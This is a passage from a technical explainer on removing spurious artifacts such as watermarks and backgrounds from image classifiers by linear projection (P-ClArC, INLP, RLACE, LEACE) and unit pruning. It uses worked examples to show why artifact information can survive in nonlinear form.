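# Artifact information that survives linear projection or unit pruning

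## How artifacts are taken out of a trained model

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the outputs match the labels on many example images. Training only compares outputs with labels, so if something irrelevant to the task tends to appear alongside a label in the training images (a watermark, a hospital's marker on an X-ray, water behind a bird), the network can lower its error by relying on it. Such a feature is an artifact, and a decision rule that uses it in place of the intended features is a shortcut. Many papers call relying on shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do sums in the early 1900s but was picking up cues from the examiner's body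 language.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why networks so often learn shortcuts. Labels don't specify which features define a waterbird. The artifact is often easier to learn than the bird's features, and when those features are noisier than the artifact, the artifact is the better predictor on the training data. Test images usually come from the same source and share the artifact, so a network that relies on it still scores well on the test set.

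The obvious way to remove artifacts is to clean the data and train again, but this requires the original data, can be very expensive, and discards images that may hold plenty the network could usefully learn from. Researchers are therefore interested in editing the trained model instead. One such edit, projection, deletes a direction from the network's internal numbers, and another, pruning, switches off chosen components.

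### A watermark on its way through a network

In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, many training images in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the middle. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, uses this watermark to predict the class. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined 20 pretrained networks and found that the outputs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also respond to such watermarks. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were susceptible.

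A watermarked photograph of a carton enters the network as a grid of pixel values. The first layer computes a new set of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes another set from the previous layer's output. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for one image is its activation, and each coordinate of that vector is a unit. In a convolutional network such as VGG16, a unit is a channel, which is a pattern detector applied across the whole picture. It produces a map of responses, and researchers usually take the map's average or maximum to get a single number.

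Some units respond to a recognisable feature. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a unit, number 341 in its layer, that activated consistently on text within or laid over an image. The 500 images that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so its value was informative about the label. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of such values. If the weight from a watermark unit to "carton" is large and positive, the same watermark on a photograph of a cat also raises that photograph's "carton" score.

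For correction, it helps to split the network at some layer. The part before the split, the feature extractor, turns the image into an activation *a*. The part after it, the head, turns *a* into class scores.

A network may not represent the watermark in a single unit. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual complications: several units may represent the same concept, one unit may react to several unrelated concepts, and a layer typically has to represent more concepts than it has units. Researchers therefore often model a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of units. The artifact direction is the vector along which activations shift when the artifact is present. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activation alone whether the image carried a watermark. A linear probe computes one weighted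 sum of the units and compares it with a threshold. The probe does not change how the network runs.

### Projection: deleting a direction

The best-known form of projection in image classifiers is Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. It starts from a concept activation vector (CAV). To fit one, the researcher runs images with and without the watermark through the feature extractor and records the activations. The researcher then trains a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations by the widest margin. The CAV, written *h*, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary.

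Both sets of images used to fit the vector should come from the same class. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the watermark is correlated with the class, so a vector fitted across classes points partly toward the watermark and partly toward cardboard boxes.

A second way to fit the vector is the pattern-CAV, which is the covariance between the activations and the watermark label, divided by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the average activation with the watermark minus the average without it. According to Pahde and colleagues, the support vector machine detects the artifact better, while the pattern-CAV more precisely follows the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. The two vectors can differ because a detector also has to cancel out whatever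 else varies in the images, so the vector that best detects an artifact may be the wrong one to delete.

With *h* in hand, the edit is

a′ = a − λ(x)h

where λ(x) is a number that depends on the image x. P-ClArC chooses it so that every activation ends up with the value along *h* that clean images have on average. If *h* has length 1 and *z* is the mean activation of the clean images, that means

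λ(x) = h·(a − z)

and a line of algebra gives h·a′ = h·z, whatever the image was.

An invented example with two units shows the arithmetic. Let *h* = (0.6, 0.8), and let clean images average 1 along *h*. A watermarked image has activation (5, 5), so its value along *h* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Then λ = 7 − 1 = 6, and the edit subtracts 6*h* = (3.6, 4.8), leaving (1.4, 0.2). The value along *h* is now 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, and the component perpendicular to *h* is unchanged.

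The edit adds a layer between the extractor and the head and does not require changing any of the original network's weights. The head then receives the same value along *h* for every image, so it cannot use that value to tell a watermarked image from a clean one. Resetting the value to the clean average instead of zero keeps the representations of clean images close to what they were and gives the head values like those it received in training.

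This method relies on two assumptions. The first, which Anders and colleagues call strong, is that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to *h*. The second, which they derive from the first, is that clean images hardly vary along *h*. Either assumption may fail. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found that artifact CAVs correlate strongly with the directions of other concepts, in which case deleting the watermark also deletes part of a concept the classifier legitimately needs. It proposes applying the edit only to images that meet a condition, such as the artifact seeming to be present.

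This reactive version can help a good deal. Pahde and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions after adding a black microscope-like circle to 20% of the melanoma images. The network scored 87% on clean test images and 28% when every image had the circle. The reactive edit raised accuracy on images with the circle to 60%, still 27 points below the accuracy on clean images, which stayed at 87%.

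P-ClArC removes one fitted direction, so other linear probes may still detect the artifact. LEACE, a later method, is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

### Pruning: switching units off

Pruning removes units rather than projecting out a direction, so the researcher has to decide which units respond to the artifact. To do this, Bykov and colleagues took 998 ImageNet pictures, made copies stamped with random seven-character strings, and recorded how strongly each unit responded to the originals and to the copies.

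They scored each unit by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image gets a higher value from the unit than a randomly chosen normal image, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A score of 0 is as informative as 1, because it means the watermark reliably lowers the unit's value, so they ranked units by the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC.

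They then trained a new last layer for the pretrained network DenseNet-161 on a different set of photographs, leaving out the most sensitive units. Leaving out 0.5% of the units significantly reduced the new classifier's response to Chinese watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy.

That procedure withholds the flagged units from a new classifier, while hard pruning changes an existing one. It sets the flagged units to zero, or equivalently zeroes their outgoing weights, and leaves the rest unchanged. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) did this to a melanoma detector built on VGG16 in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They labelled its units using a model trained on skin images and text, and pruned 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer, including units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin.

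For many artifacts, nobody has stamped copies or labels. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) scores a unit by its median activation on the images of a class that the network gets wrong, minus its median on those it gets right. A unit with a positive score is more active when the network errs, as one would expect of a background detector when a waterbird appears on land. The method zeroes those units and retrains the last layer. Among softer variants, EGEM scales units down according to how little they activate on data known to be clean.

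Geometrically, hard pruning is a projection that can delete only axes of the activation space, one per pruned unit. This makes it simple to carry out and easy to inspect, but also imprecise. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon point out in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that a unit may serve both a valid strategy and a flawed one. Zeroing such a unit to remove the flawed strategy also removes the valid one.

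### Residual connections

In VGG16 each layer replaces the numbers it receives, so everything the head knows about the image has to pass through the cut. Many later networks, including ResNets and the transformers used for both images and text, work by addition. They consist of blocks, and each block adds its output to a running sum:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Fₖ(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the sum as it reaches block k, and Fₖ is whatever that block computes from it. The path that carries xₖ forward around the block is the residual connection. If block 3 writes a watermark signal into the sum, the signal stays there for blocks 4, 5 and 6 to read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it. (ResNets also set negative values to zero after each addition and resize the sum at a few points, which complicates this picture without overturning it.)

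The effect of an edit therefore depends heavily on where it is made. A projection applied to the running sum after block 3 acts on everything that blocks 1 to 3 have written. Pruning units inside block 3 affects only what block 3 adds, so it leaves a watermark signal written by block 1 unchanged. In both cases, the later blocks still compute from the edited sum and add to it.

The evidence suggests that shortcuts are not located in a single layer, so targeting one layer probably won't avoid the problem. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separated the encoding of the artifact from the loss of the intended features in vision models, and found neither process confined to a single layer. Earlier blocks typically contributed more to the encoding, and later blocks more to the loss.

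### Present, readable, used

"The artifact is gone" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from merging them.

- **Present:** does the activation still carry any information about the artifact, in any form whatever?
- **Readable:** can a given kind of reader, say a linear probe, extract that information?
- **Used:** does the model's output change when the artifact alone changes?

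Any information a probe can read must be present where the probe reads it, and any information the output uses must be present at every point that all routes to the output pass through. The converses do not hold, because an activation can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract, and a probe can easily extract information to which the head gives no weight. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a linear probe shows only that a model encodes a concept, and that a different test is needed to show that the model uses it, such as checking whether a small step along the CAV raises a class score.

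The standard test bed for whether a network uses an artifact is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the artifact is the background, which usually matches the bird. Bird type and background together make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average training accuracy.

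Papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups when each is measured separately. In the original experiments, a network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Later methods have raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but this gap is still the standard example of a model relying on a shortcut.

Waterbirds also differs from the watermark case because every image has some background, so P-ClArC has no natural "clean" average to which it could reset the activations. Delzer and Bender note that with artifacts of this sort, one has to choose which version to treat as clean. When background and bird type are correlated, a probe can predict the background well by using features of the bird, and only a test on balanced groups can show whether it is detecting the background itself.

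Corrections are usually reported with evidence that they worked, but that evidence answers only some of these questions. Dreyer and colleagues found that pruning slightly improved their melanoma detector on clean images, from 71.4% to 72.8% on the melanoma cases. But when they tinted the test images red, accuracy on the non-melanoma cases still fell by over 20%, even though they had pruned the units labelled as red skin. After P-ClArC, every image has the same value along *h*, so the AUROC of that value as a watermark detector is exactly 0.5, and the model is bound to pass any test that reuses *h*. A new probe trained on the edited activations can use any other pattern that still differs between watermarked and clean images, so it may find the watermark in a model that has passed such a test.

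## What projecting out a direction guarantees

Some edits block every linear probe, including probes trained after the edit. An edit does this if and only if it gives images with the watermark and images without it the same average activation.

### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called a set of vectors guarded against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common label. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, put the definition in terms of loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Activations linearly guard an artifact if, for every loss that is convex in the probe's score, no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which gives every image the same score. A loss is convex if its graph never rises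 above the straight line segment between any two of its points. The usual losses for linear probes are convex, including cross-entropy for logistic regression and hinge loss for support vector machines.

Belrose and colleagues proved that the following statements are equivalent:

- The activations linearly guard the artifact.
- The average activation is the same with the artifact as without it. (If the artifact has more than two versions, all of their averages are equal.)
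- Every unit has zero covariance with the artifact label.

The proof that equal averages block every linear probe uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. For any linear probe with a convex loss, the average loss on the watermarked images is therefore at least the loss at their average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is the score of their average activation. The same holds for the clean images. If both groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so the probe's loss over all images is at least the loss from a constant guess that gives every image this score. The probe therefore cannot beat the best constant guess.

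Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear probe can beat the best constant guess under cross-entropy. At the constant guess, the slope of the loss along the difference between the averages is zero only if the averages are equal. When they differ, adding a small weight along that difference, with the right sign, lowers the loss.

If a share *p* of the images has the artifact, the covariance between a unit and the artifact label is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the unit's average on images with the artifact and its average on images without it, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

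*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) points out that this guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy. In an invented example, a single unit has the value 1 for 90% of clean images and −9 for the other 10%, and the value −1 for 90% of watermarked images and 9 for the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the unit linearly guards the watermark, yet a threshold at 0 labels 90% of the images correctly. Logistic regression would not find this threshold, because the rare images on the wrong side are so far out that they cancel the gain from all the others. The example is contrived, but it shows that "no linear probe" means that no linear probe succeeds as measured by a convex loss. A probe trained to the minimum of a strictly convex loss gives every guarded image the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

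The last layer of an image classifier is usually linear, so the theorem implies that if the edit comes just before that layer, every class score has the same average over watermarked and clean images. In the ideal case, the watermark shifts every activation by the same vector, and deleting that vector's direction makes the activations of a photograph and its watermarked copy identical. If the shift varies from image to image, only its average is sure to disappear.

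Of the two vectors from the previous section, the theorem supports deleting the pattern-CAV, because it is the difference between the two averages. P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV therefore achieves linear guardedness on the images used to fit the vector, but with a support vector machine's vector it generally does not. Apart from a constant offset, the pattern-CAV version is the same edit as Mean Projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* for removing gender from word vectors.

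### The LEACE formula

Many edits satisfy the condition, including the useless one of setting every activation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance, among all those that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Its formula is

a′ = a − W⁺QW(a − μ)

where μ is the average activation over all the images used for fitting. The rest of the formula has three steps:

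1. **Whiten.** The matrix W rescales and rotates the centred activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
2. **Project.** The matrix Q keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the artifact's covariance with the activations. For a yes-or-no artifact, this is a single direction.
3. **Unwhiten.** The matrix W⁺ returns that part to the original coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from *a*.

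For a yes-or-no artifact the formula simplifies. Write δ for the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it, and *g* for the weights of the linear detector that least-squares regression would fit. Then

a′ = a − [g·(a − μ) / g·δ] δ

LEACE subtracts along δ, and the detector *g* determines how much. It therefore needs both the detector, to measure the artifact, and the pattern δ, to remove it, even though choosing a CAV seemed to require picking one or the other.

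An invented example shows what this gains over deleting δ alone. Suppose a watermark raises unit 1 by 4 and does not affect unit 2. Both units also vary across images for other reasons, each with a variance of 1, and this variation has a correlation of 0.58 between the units. P-ClArC with the pattern-CAV would set unit 1 to a constant, losing everything else that unit 1 carried. LEACE would replace unit 1 with the value predicted from unit 2, which is unit 1's average plus 0.58 times unit 2's deviation from its own average. This removes the watermark's shift but keeps the variation that the two units share.

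Most earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each activation to the nearest point in the subspace that remains. Belrose and colleagues point out that guardedness determines which directions the edit must delete, but not which subspace the edited activations should lie in. Choosing that subspace well makes the average change smaller than an orthogonal projection would. The resulting projection is generally oblique, meaning that the deleted direction is not perpendicular to the subspace that remains.

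### When the fitted direction is wrong

Suppose activations with and without the watermark are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and their averages differ by 4 along the watermark's true direction. The best linear probe has an AUROC of Φ(*s*/√2), where *s* is the distance between the averages and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Before any edit, *s* = 4 and the AUROC is 0.998.

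If the researcher deletes a fitted direction that is 30 degrees away from the shift, the edit removes the part of the shift along that direction and leaves the perpendicular part, which is 4 × sin 30° = 2. The probe that supplied the direction falls to exactly 0.5. A new linear probe can still reach Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, because the variation in the remaining directions is unchanged.

| Error in the fitted direction | Shift that remains | Best AUROC for a fresh linear probe |
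|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5° | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 10° | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 3.46 | 0.99 |

The stronger the artifact's signal, the more accurate the direction has to be. If the original shift were 8 instead of 4, a 10-degree error would leave an AUROC of about 0.84.

Errors of this size can arise even with unlimited data. In the two-unit example, the watermark moves only unit 1, but the best linear detector also gives unit 2 a weight of −0.58 to cancel some of the irrelevant variation in unit 1. This puts the detector's direction 30 degrees away from the direction of the watermark's shift. Projecting out the detector's direction leaves half the shift, and a newly trained probe can reach an AUROC of 0.88.

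Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in *Navigating Neural Space* by inserting artifacts into images and comparing each altered image with its original. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also used synthetic birds whose parts they could swap. The pattern-CAV was closer to the true shift than the support vector machine's vector was, on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16.

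#### Probes that use the wrong features

A probe may also learn features that merely correlate with the artifact, even when they don't improve its accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe that maximises its margin can put weight on the task's features even if the artifact's own features are enough for perfect accuracy and occupy separate units.

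The few images closest to the boundary determine a maximum-margin probe, so a chance correlation among them can tilt it. Suppose one unit responds only to the watermark, and its value is 1 for the hardest watermarked images and −1 for the hardest clean ones. This unit alone separates the two groups with a margin of 1. If those same watermarked images also happen to have a value of 0.5 on the cardboard unit, and the clean ones −0.5, tilting the probe toward the cardboard unit by 27 degrees widens the margin to 1.12. The maximum-margin probe is therefore the tilted one. Projecting out its direction leaves part of the watermark signal and deletes part of the cardboard signal. It also mixes the two, so a classifier that previously used only the cardboard unit may now respond to the watermark.

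Kumar and colleagues tested this on text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept took only one value, so training did not reward using it and a good removal method should have left the classifiers unchanged. They then applied INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. On synthetic sentences, the classifiers detected number words, and INLP was used to remove sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%), and it fell faster when the two labels were more strongly correlated. Stopping INLP early did not help. In one setting, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length alone moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit, so INLP had made a clean classifier use the concept it was meant to remove.

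The results on real text were similar. The task was to detect contradictions in sentence pairs from MultiNLI, and the concept was the presence of negation words. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated at all.

This is a good argument against using a probe's weights as the artifact direction, but it applies less directly to LEACE and the pattern-CAV, which use averages and covariances rather than a margin. They can still pick up features that correlate with the watermark, and linear guardedness requires deleting those too. Fitting within one class helps only partly, because the watermark may still correlate with other properties of the images in that class, such as their source website or camera.

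### From INLP to LEACE

Researchers developed most of these methods on language models, usually to remove gender from representations of text. The experiments are still relevant to image classifiers because the methods use only vectors and labels.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) came first. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what was left, so each new classifier had to find a direction perpendicular to all the previous ones. After 35 rounds on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions carried gender information.

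Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. They framed erasure as a game between two players. One trains the best linear predictor of the concept, and the other chooses a projection that makes this predictor do as badly as possible. They solved the game exactly for a probe with squared loss and found that the best direction to delete is that of the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP's first step instead deletes the direction of the best regression's weights, which is generally different, so INLP needs further rounds to remove what the first one missed.

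Their experiment with biographies shows how large the difference can be. They represented each biography as a vector from BERT, a pretrained language model, and reduced the vector to 300 dimensions. They then measured how well linear classifiers could predict the person's gender, which they wanted to remove, and profession, which they wanted to keep.

| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
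|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Always guessing the most common label | – | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Removing one well-chosen direction had the same effect as removing about a hundred with INLP, and it hurt task performance much less. Similarly, a single projection with Mean Projection kept linear classifiers from recovering the concept from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a concept occupies.

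RLACE also worked on images in a simple test. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces, with concepts such as glasses, smiles and beards. Deleting one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. For glasses, the projection equalised the groups by giving every face something like a pair of sunglasses.

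LEACE uses a formula instead of RLACE's game, and it ran about a hundred times faster. On the BERT biographies, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance with a small edit. Belrose and colleagues also compared it with INLP on part of speech, which had 18 values. Each round of INLP can delete 18 directions, one for each value, so 20 rounds cut the rank of BERT's activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) by 360. A linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE cut the rank by only 17, because the average activations for 18 values differ along at most 17 independent directions.

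Such excess deletions can mislead experiments as well as damage models. Researchers often remove a concept to see whether a model relies on it, but if the method deletes hundreds of directions, a drop in performance may have little to do with the concept. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

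### New images

LEACE makes the averages equal on the images used to fit it. They will differ slightly on new images because LEACE estimates them from a finite sample. A newly trained linear probe can use this difference.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rough formula for it in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose there are *n* fitting images, a share *p* of which have the artifact, and each activation has *m* units. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance that remains between the true averages is approximately

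(m − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The projection removes the estimated difference exactly, leaving only the part of the estimation error perpendicular to it. Each extra unit adds a little more error. If the artifact's signal is strong compared with this error, the amount that remains barely depends on the signal's strength, so an obvious watermark leaves about as much behind as a fainter one.

For activations with 768 units and a watermark on half the images, the formula implies that a linear probe aligned with the residue would have an AUROC of about 0.89 if the projection was fitted on 1,000 images, 0.65 with 10,000 and 0.55 with 100,000. Rare artifacts are harder to erase, so if only 5% of the 10,000 images have the watermark, the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.82. These are upper reference values, since a real probe has to learn the residue's direction from limited data.

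Measured leaks can be much smaller. He et al. applied LEACE to activations from four pretrained vision models on photographs of celebrities' faces, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. In every case, a linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On photographs of new people, linear probes had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* reports the same pattern in an image classifier, where linear probes did no better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE but beat it on held-out data.

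New data may differ in kind from the data used to fit the edit. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used separate data to fit the edit, train the probe and test it. Earlier studies had often fitted the edit and trained the probe on the same data, which guarantees that LEACE looks perfect. With gender and profession in BERT, LEACE still came close to the ideal. With speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model, none of the five methods they compared confined the information to a subspace that also worked for recordings of new speakers. A watermark in a new typeface might cause a similar problem for an image classifier, though they did not test images.

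A linear probe at chance on the fitting images is therefore no evidence that the edit works on other images, because the probe would be at chance even if the fitting sample were far too small.

### Limits of the guarantee

Linear guardedness protects only against linear classifiers, even when the estimates are perfect. After INLP reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on the GloVe vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer that recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After RLACE, similar networks exceeded 90%. Two groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, such as in their covariances, which *MANCE* (2026) identifies as information a nonlinear probe can use after LEACE. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise giving the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as a network's last layer.

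The position of the edit therefore matters. If the edit comes just before a linear last layer, the guarantee covers the class scores. If it comes earlier, the remaining layers together compute a nonlinear function, which may still use the artifact. The guarantee also does not apply to activations at other layers, although one can fit a separate LEACE edit at each layer in turn. Even with a linear last layer, the step that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues note that with three or more classes, another classifier trained on those probabilities may recover the erased information. The guarantee also does not prevent a classifier from regaining some of its bias when it is refitted on the edited activations.

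When an artifact is associated with the label, it can also be predicted from the label alone, and no edit to the activations can change that. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the artifact was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

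Linear guardedness nevertheless requires every linear score, including the score for a collapsed lung, to have the same average on images with and without a tube. An accurate score should be higher on average for images with tubes, since far more of those patients have the condition. LEACE must remove this difference along with the shortcut. With activations from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays, the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUROC of a small nonlinear classifier fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

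Fitting the edit within a single diagnosis avoids much of this loss, but the guarantee covers only images with that diagnosis. If the edit is fitted on all the images, a linear classifier can still sometimes detect the tube among patients who share a diagnosis.

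## Artifact information held in nonlinear form

Activations that satisfy linear guardedness can still carry information about the artifact in how they spread around their shared average, and a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network can extract it.

### A watermark in two units

Suppose an activation has two units, *u* and *v*. The value of *u* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the image. If the image has a watermark, *v* = *u*; otherwise, *v* = −*u*. Watermarked images therefore have the activation (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and clean images have (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

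Both groups average (0, 0), so the activations already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE leaves them unchanged. The four points are the corners of a square, with the watermarked images on one diagonal and the clean images on the other, and every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product *uv* is 1 for every watermarked image and −1 for every clean one, so a probe that multiplies the two units classifies every image correctly.

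Pruning would miss this watermark too. Each of the two units is +1 and −1 equally often in both groups, so a method that scores units one at a time, like that of Bykov and colleagues, would flag neither.

A later layer can easily turn the product into something a linear probe can read. Many networks pass each weighted sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Two such units are enough to compute the absolute value of *u* + *v*:

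| Image | *u* | *v* | ReLU(*u* + *v*) | ReLU(−*u* − *v*) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Watermarked | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on the new layer can get the right answer every time by adding the two outputs and comparing the sum with 1.

Applying LEACE again at the new layer still leaves the watermark recoverable. It makes the sum of the two outputs the same for every image, but their difference is still 2 or −2 for watermarked images and 0 for clean ones. The difference averages 0 in both groups, so linear probes fail again, but one more ReLU layer can recover the watermark by taking the absolute value of the difference.

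### Differences in covariance

In the two-unit example, the covariance between *u* and *v* is 1 for watermarked images and −1 for clean ones. A quadratic probe, which uses the units' values, squares and pairwise products, can detect such a difference.

Images with and without an artifact may differ in the variance of a single unit. For example, a mid-grey watermark darkens bright photographs and brightens dark ones. This could narrow the spread of a brightness unit's values without changing their average, and a probe could then detect the watermark from the unit's distance from its average.

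Covariances in a real network will rarely differ as sharply as in the example, but weak differences add up. Suppose *u* and *v* follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 in watermarked images and −0.5 in clean ones. The best probe for this pair has an AUROC of only 0.75. With ten independent such pairs, the best probe reaches 0.99.

The watermark can survive even if the covariances also match. If three units are each +1 or −1 at random, except that their product is always 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, both groups have the same averages and covariances. Only a probe that can combine all three units will find the watermark.

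### LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found background information held in nonlinear form in an image classifier. They built a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training birds in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. The background therefore predicts the training labels as well as the bird does.

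The validation and test sets each contain 256 birds, half of them waterbirds. Every bird appears once on land and once on water, for 512 images per set, and no bird appears in more than one set. A probe therefore can't use the bird to predict the background. The estimated background direction is the difference between the average activations on land and on water for 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

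The classifier was DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained on unlabelled images, with a small three-layer network on top. All of its weights were trainable. With ordinary training, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

The team then trained the model with LEACE applied at layer 9 and measured how well different probes could detect the background in the edited activations:

| Probe at layer 9, after LEACE | AUROC |
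|---|---|
| Original background direction | 0.44 |
| Newly trained linear probe | 0.59 |
| Original nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |
| Newly trained nonlinear probe | above 0.98 |

After LEACE, linear probes were close to chance, while nonlinear probes could still detect the background almost perfectly. A small linear signal remained, as expected, because LEACE guarantees equal averages only on the images used to fit it. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers of the edit. At layer 9, simple projection and INLP similarly reduced detection along the original direction to chance, but a new nonlinear probe still worked.

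Fel and colleagues attribute the result to a difference in covariance. At layer 9, the images with land and water backgrounds had the same average activation, but their covariances had different orientations, so the two clouds of points shared a centre and stretched in different directions. A nonlinear probe trained on only the two directions in which the activations varied most still reached an AUROC of 0.842. In their account, the next layers turn the difference in covariance back into a difference in averages by computing something like products of their inputs.

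The measurements only partly support this explanation. They show that the covariances differed and that linear readability returned, but not that the difference in covariances caused the return. Attention, which moves information between parts of an image in a transformer, could also have restored the background information from elsewhere in the image.

The result also depended on the layer. When the team applied the same erasure methods at the last layer of DINOv2, the original direction and a newly trained nonlinear probe both failed. The team suggests that a nonlinear code forms only where later layers can use it, and that a linear classifier could not use such a code. But a three-layer nonlinear classifier came after the edit in these runs, so this can't be the whole explanation.

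A second last-layer experiment provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because the team compared probes before the edit and so didn't measure what remained after it. They refitted LEACE at every training step, and nonlinear probes never beat linear ones by more than 0.004 AUROC. But linear probes already scored above 0.96, which left nonlinear probes almost no room to do better.

### Why ReLU layers carry such codes

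The two-unit example assumed the relationship between *u* and *v*. Fel and colleagues argue in an appendix that ReLU layers produce this kind of relationship by themselves, because other features determine whether a ReLU unit responds to the artifact.

For example, suppose a legitimate feature *a* is either 3 or −3, and *b*, which is independent of *a*, is 1 if the image has a watermark and −1 if it doesn't. The activation has three units, which hold *a*, *b* and ReLU(*a* + *b*).

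| *a* | Watermark | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | The same unit after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
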